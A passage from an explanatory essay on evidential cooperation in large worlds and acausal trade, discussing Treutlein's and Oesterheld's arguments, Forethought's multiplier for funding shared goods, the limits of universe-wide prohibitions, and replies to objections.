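| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gains fall roughly in proportion to the square of the belief, because each side gives less and expects fewer partners to give. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if the value rises with the logarithm of resources.

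The agents also have to settle on terms without talking. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values to capture all possible gains. He thinks they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. But it is unclear what "without a deal" means when nobody has made an offer. If agents assume that each party starts from the position that gives it the most bargaining power, some can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A subgroup might also do better by cooperating only among its own members.

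### Trading with a particular partner

In *acausal trade*, a related idea, each party predicts what a particular partner will do, perhaps by simulating it in detail, and cooperates only if it predicts that the partner will cooperate too. Each side's cooperation rewards the other's. ECL doesn't require agents to identify or reward each other, because their similarity makes one agent's choice evidence about the others' choices.

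When two agents try to predict each other, the first must work out what the second predicts about the first, and so on without end. Barasz and colleagues (2014) showed that computer programs that know each other's code can sometimes escape this loop. Treutlein thinks humans might manage ECL but that acausal trade probably requires superhuman AI.

But he doubts there is a principled difference between the two. If another agent resembles me without being identical, I have to work out what it would do in its own circumstances while it works out the same about me. That is much the same problem as prediction. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, said this was connected to his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

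The abolitionists could try acausal trade with a farm owner beyond their reach. They might predict what he wants, provide it here, and expect him to close his farm in return. But they have nothing to offer an owner who wants only a prosperous life on his own land, because the trade depends on him caring about what happens here.

### The multiplier

Forethought applies ECL to moral public goods. If a person spends a dollar on self-sims (simulations of himself), he has evidence that agents who reason like him are buying their own, but he values only the ones that his exact copies buy. If he spends it on consensium, which everyone values, he has evidence that they are buying it too, and he values all of it. The advantage of choosing consensium is therefore

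multiplier = (correlated agents who share the consensus value) ÷ (correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic value).

The switch is worthwhile if the multiplier is larger than the factor by which he prefers a dollar of self-sims to a dollar of consensium. That factor was five billion in the example of 10 billion people with $100 trillion. Suppose a million billion correlated agents value consensium. If a thousand of them are his exact copies, the multiplier is a trillion, which is 200 times what he needs. If a million of them are his copies, it is only a billion, and he keeps buying self-sims. A larger universe doesn't change his decision if it contains proportionately more of both groups.

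A person who cares only about his own consumption, and not his copies', shares that value with no one else. This gives him the full multiplier of a million billion, so the most self-centred people may be the easiest to persuade. Forethought suggests that multipliers could exceed 10³⁰.

The temptation to free-ride disappears as well. In the 10-billion-person example, each person did best by keeping her money while the rest paid. If her choice is perfectly correlated with the others' choices, she can't expect that outcome, because keeping her money would be evidence that everyone else is keeping theirs. Her choice is between a world where everybody pays and one where nobody does, so she pays without a tax or a contract. Uncorrelated people may still keep their money, but that doesn't change her reasoning, since they would have kept it whatever she did.

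ECL could also change how a lone ruler spends. The sole owner of the $100 trillion bought no consensium because nobody else could match his spending, but agents beyond reach could match it. With a multiplier of 10 billion, he would behave like a member of the agreement among 10 billion people and keep only $100 for himself. With a multiplier of a trillion, under the same formula he would spend one cent on food and shelter, so the formula can't realistically describe people's behavior at that scale.

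If Forethought is right, funding for shared goods would depend much less on how widely people share power on Earth and more on which goods the cooperating agents value in common. Forethought hopes that a coalition of very different minds would fund things with broader appeal than human favourites. It also raises the possibility that civilisations capable of ECL mostly value what is useful to any civilisation, such as survival, growth and knowledge. To a preservationist, a coalition that funded growth everywhere would look a lot like Carlsmith's locusts.

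### Why it can't secure a prohibition

ECL can raise or lower a total, but a worldwide prohibition fails if even one civilisation breaks it. Oesterheld illustrates how weak correlations add up by supposing that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, and that our cooperation makes each of the others 1% more likely to cooperate. Suppose 10 trillion civilisations have factory farms, and cooperating means closing them. A billion of those civilisations are correlated with ours, so if ours closes its farms, we should expect about 10 million more to do the same. Minimisers would count that as a large gain, but abolitionists would still face more than 9.99 trillion civilisations with farms.

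Stronger correlations wouldn't solve this, because the agents who don't correlate with us would remain, as would those who reject the value. Oesterheld imagines Hofstadter's game played by 20 sadists whose prize is time to torture a slave. If they reason alike, they cooperate, and the result is more torture. Being good at this kind of reasoning doesn't improve anyone's goals, and a universe-wide compromise would also give some weight to the wishes of such agents.

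Oesterheld replies that value systems differ more about which future to create than about which to avoid. Almost all count war, suffering, premature death and extinction as bad, so ECL may do more to reduce widely hated evils than to create any particular utopia. But near-universal agreement is not enough for a strict abolitionist, who wants a practice to occur nowhere. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible practice probably occurs somewhere, so the abolitionist's goal is unreachable whatever anyone does.

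Abolitionists who also care how many farms there are could still gain a great deal from such cooperation, and ECL would give them reasons to behave differently at home. Campaigning only for their own rule would be evidence that people elsewhere are campaigning for opposing rules, so the efforts might cancel out. Seizing power to impose their rule would be evidence that groups with worse rules are seizing power where they can. Oesterheld recommends that people who accept his argument promote cooperation between rivals, a wider variety of values and moral reflection.

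### Replies to the doubters

Few people now seem to be developing these ideas. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which hosts Oesterheld's paper, has researched them, but according to its *Overview*, ECL is not currently a research priority. Organisations drop topics for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

The decision theory behind such cooperation is a minority view among philosophers. In a survey published in 2014, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known case on which the theories disagree, and about 20% gave the other answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer. Experiments can't settle which theory is right, because if I cooperate with my copy and we both win, a causal theorist will say that my copy would have cooperated anyway and that I would have won more by defecting.

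Defenders offer two replies that don't require causal theorists to change their view. One is that a causal theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating, since her copies would inherit the commitment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe constantly splits into branches, so she would have many such copies. But her commitment can't influence agents who already exist elsewhere, so this reply supports only a small part of ECL.

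The other reply, which Treutlein mentions, is a wager. Suppose someone is 95% sure of causal decision theory. If it is correct, cooperating loses her 1 unit. If evidential decision theory is correct, cooperating brings a trillion. The expected gain is then far larger than the expected loss. But by this reasoning, any theory with high enough stakes would determine her choice, however unlikely the theory is. Oesterheld denies that ECL relies on unlikely outcomes in this way, because a billion separate 1% chances add up to a nearly certain 10 million cooperators. This addresses the worry about weak correlations but not the worry about the theory, because if evidential decision theory is wrong, cooperating brings no gain anywhere.

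Another possible problem is that the only agents who reason enough like us for our decisions to be correlated are near-copies who want the same things, so we have no need to trade with them. Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions can be combined with almost any set of values. Brian Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, agree that decisions shouldn't be based only on their causal effects, but they have very different values.

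How the correlations are spread across types matters more than how strong they are. If my choice is equally weak evidence about agents of both types, the gains and losses in Treutlein's condition shrink in proportion, and the deal is as good as before. In the three-for-one example with two equally common types, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5. If my choice is ten times stronger evidence about my own type than about the other, the loss counts for ten times as much relative to the gain, 5 against 1.5, and I should refuse. The three researchers who wrote Forethought's essay disagree about how closely people's ways of deciding correlate with their idiosyncratic values, and so about how large this multiplier is.

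Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks evolution would rarely produce them. Their number is also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

Guesses about what distant agents want are even less reliable. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A mind that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. An attempt to satisfy distant agents could fail in the same way. Oesterheld thinks that getting their values slightly wrong would still be much better than nothing, and that if evolved beings have similar values, an attempt that failed to satisfy one group would often satisfy another with similar values. He also points out that nobody knows how common their own values are. Humans disagree widely, so it would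 be odd to assume that most other agents in the universe agree with oneself.

People could also avoid guessing by leaving the choice to better-informed successors, including AI systems that reason correctly about decisions. This helps only if the successors still care about distant agents.

Infinity may be the hardest problem. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, but he says that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. The multiplier then becomes one infinite number divided by another, which has no definite value. Comparing how common the two kinds of agent are in a typical region might give it a value, but that value would depend on how people chose the regions. A finite amount of help also doesn't increase an infinite total. These problems affect many other theories about the good of the whole universe, and Oesterheld expects that solving them would leave most of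 his conclusions unchanged.
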